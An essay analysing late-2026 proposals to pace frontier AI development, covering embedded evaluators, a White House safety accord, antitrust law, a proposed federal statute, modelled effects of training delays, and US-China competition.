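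Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf thinks the comparison undermines Amodei's case, because banks admit supervisors only when governments require it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects voluntary evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also asks who will pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so he expects that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for one.

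METR's non-profit status partly answers this concern, since Andersen earned large fees from Enron. Evaluators could still be tempted to take a job at a company they had inspected, though a waiting period before they could join would reduce that temptation. Karpf's point about government force is harder to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and would be most tempted to do so when the findings were worst. An evaluator who knows this may soften a report to keep access for the next one.

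### The White House Accord

Two and a half weeks after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading, because the accord concerns today's frontier models. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" whenever they mean AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including any risk that they gain unintended access to other people's computers. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

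Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the agreement. They also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. For now, the agreement creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may train or release models. A developer could double its pace and comply fully if its auditors and board were satisfied. The accord could still help a future agreement on pace, which would need the same outside inspectors. But the reports go to a company's own directors, who also answer to its shareholders.

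Views differed on how much the accord had achieved. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start that the whole industry could agree to, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei also called it only a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access two weeks later, but it had promised that access before the accord existed. A better test of the accord is whether companies that had made no such promise give evaluators access.

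### Could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

Developers who agree with one another to slow down may break American antitrust law. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. An antitrust suit followed on 18 September.

The legal theory against joint pacing rests on the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Suppose five companies have models ready for March and agree to release them in June. Their customers pay for older models for three more months, and no company loses business to another. Apart from its motive, the agreement is the same as a cartel's agreement to limit supply.

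A good motive may not make the agreement legal. A US society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a profession can't defend such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who said that competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

Developers have better defences. A company that decides on its own to wait has made no agreement, even if its rivals then do the same. Competitors may also jointly ask the government for a law that slows all of them. Courts usually treat common safety standards more leniently than limits on output, so developers face less legal risk in agreeing how to test a model than in agreeing when to release it. Public replies such as Altman's fall between an independent decision and an agreement. They are not a contract,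 but a plaintiff could present an essay and a quick "we will do the same" as an offer and an acceptance.

Trump's signature on the accord would not settle whether it is legal under antitrust law. In 1940, oil companies accused of propping up prices told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The court ruled that informal approval gives no immunity and that companies must use whatever procedure Congress has provided to get it. Antitrust cases often take years, so developers will probably have to decide what to risk before a court gives them a clear answer.

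An antitrust exemption would remove the risk, but it might also protect agreements that have little to do with safety. The Defense Production Act already provides a narrow model. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, who then have a defence against antitrust claims as long as they keep to the approved plan. The government used this procedure for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. An AI version could cover waiting periods and incident reports, require an official at every meeting, and exclude prices.

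People who distrust the companies prefer tougher enforcement. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Companies that meet to discuss delays can easily learn each other's commercial plans, and an antitrust exemption makes that harder to punish. A law that imposes the same delay on every developer avoids this problem because the developers don't need to negotiate an agreement with each other.

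### Five principles for a law

Amodei moved towards that solution in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a federal law that would turn some of the voluntary measures into duties. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. The law would also make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would answer Karpf's objection that a company can throw them out.

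The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. The fifth principle would let the government block the training or use of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. He wants a defined procedure for such decisions, which the government lacked when it forced Anthropic's models off the market in June.

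In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports most of this on behalf of the AI Futures Project, but doubts that safety assessments are the right basis for pacing. Experts can't yet measure the risk of a new model well, so a decision to block one will be a contested judgement. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, because an inspector can count chips and hours of use without deciding whether a model is safe. But a cap is cruder, since it would also restrict research that makes models safer. If the law exempted that research, companies would have a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

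Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes protecting companies from lawsuits because they complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These positions count against the simplest version of the charge that Anthropic wants rules it can easily satisfy, because a company seeking only protection would ask for one national law and immunity for anyone who followed it.

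### What a six-week delay buys

Along with the proposals, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that he said no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future capabilities.

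Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group put the delay into its model of AI progress and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland says this is because research and development did not stop. While the run is delayed, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the later run can use those improvements.

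| Measure | Median delay before AI fully automates AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, for every improved model from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The two-week wait has more effect than the six-week delay because it applies to each new model and slows the research itself. Suppose a company's current model doubles the speed of its research and the new one triples it. During a 14-day wait, the company does 28 days' worth of ordinary research instead of 42. Making up the missing 14 days' worth at triple speed takes just under five days. After three such models, the company is two weeks behind where it would have been.

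All these figures come from one group's model and are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. Even if the true delay were ten times longer, it would be less than a month, far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Amodei's own description can also be right, because six weeks could be half of a three-month lead. The delay may therefore be a serious loss for Anthropic while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI.

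The estimate also measures only timing. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the model will be safer whenever it arrives. An evaluator could compare the company's security and alignment test results from before and after the delay, and publish whether they had improved. That would be better evidence than the length of the delay, because a company might have needed the time anyway to install hardware or prepare data.

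### China and the limits of a lead

American developers can use their lead over China to slow down, but only once. The AI Futures Project estimates that China's best models were about seven months behind in mid-2026. If American companies halved their speed and Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would last 14 months. The Americans would make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so they would gain seven months. A full stop would gain the same seven months but use up the lead in half the time. If Chinese developers depend partly on copying American advances, they will slow down too, and the lead will last longer.

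The lead therefore can't easily provide the extra year that Amodei wants. He proposes to lengthen the lead by denying China advanced chips, and the November essay supports three related bills. Lifland thinks even a longer lead won't be enough, because making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and negotiate hard. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

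Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His disagreement with Lifland is largely about how long alignment will take. Export controls and a domestic law might provide enough time if it takes two years, but no plausible American lead would be long enough if it takes ten.

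Governments have made only a small start on an agreement. During President Xi's state visit in September, the White House took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei later welcomed. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it wouldn't restrict what either country builds. In early October, The Star reported that Trump had turned down calls to cooperate with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

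Writers outside government have drafted much stricter deals. Lifland mentions his own group's *AI 2040: Plan A* and "Plan S", a draft agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025. Under Plan S, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence.

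These drafts rely on counting hardware because neither country is likely to let the other's evaluators into its laboratories. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use and monitor the chips inside. Confirming a 14-day wait would be much harder, because a company can break it by letting a few researchers use a model it already has. A rule that works well between Anthropic and METR may therefore be useless between rival governments, and negotiators may have to accept a cruder limit on computing power.

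Export controls slow China directly, but they complicate diplomacy because Chinese leaders may conclude that the United States wants to win the race rather than manage it. In the race model, that kind of hostility makes both teams less careful. American negotiators could give China a reason to accept inspections by offering to relax the controls in return. Amodei instead wants to keep the chip controls in place during the talks.

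### Who gains from a slower race?

Trent writes that Amodei's word "frontier" "functions like a moat". A leading company benefits if everyone slows down, because its rivals need time to catch up, and also if the law requires tests it already performs. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that every part of the plan would help Anthropic, which he thought was ahead when he wrote. He doubted that a company worried enough to slow the industry would still be preparing to go public. Anthropic went public in November, less than two weeks before it announced the training delay.

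OpenAI had a similar conflict. Basu reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's own share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". At the time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. New shareholders and lenders will want returns, and a voluntary delay becomes harder to defend to them as more of their money depends on the next model.

Amodei answers that a leading company can raise its competitors' safety standards. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that candidates may say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate, and if he is right, the other companies are copying a poor model.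 Even by Amodei's account, a company can have this influence without being first, so the influence doesn't fully justify staying at the front.

The objection that developers are slowing down too much deserves an equally serious answer. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Suppose AI would eventually prevent 30 million deaths a year. A two-month delay, roughly what Lifland expects from the longer waiting period, would then lead to five million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points.

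Someone who puts that chance at 10% could justify the two-month delay if it removed even a hundredth of the danger. Someone who puts it at one in 10,000 could not justify the delay this way even if it removed the danger completely. Both need to know what developers would do with the time. A company that spends two months fixing its safeguards may well reduce the danger by enough, but one that spends them preparing a larger training run probably won't.
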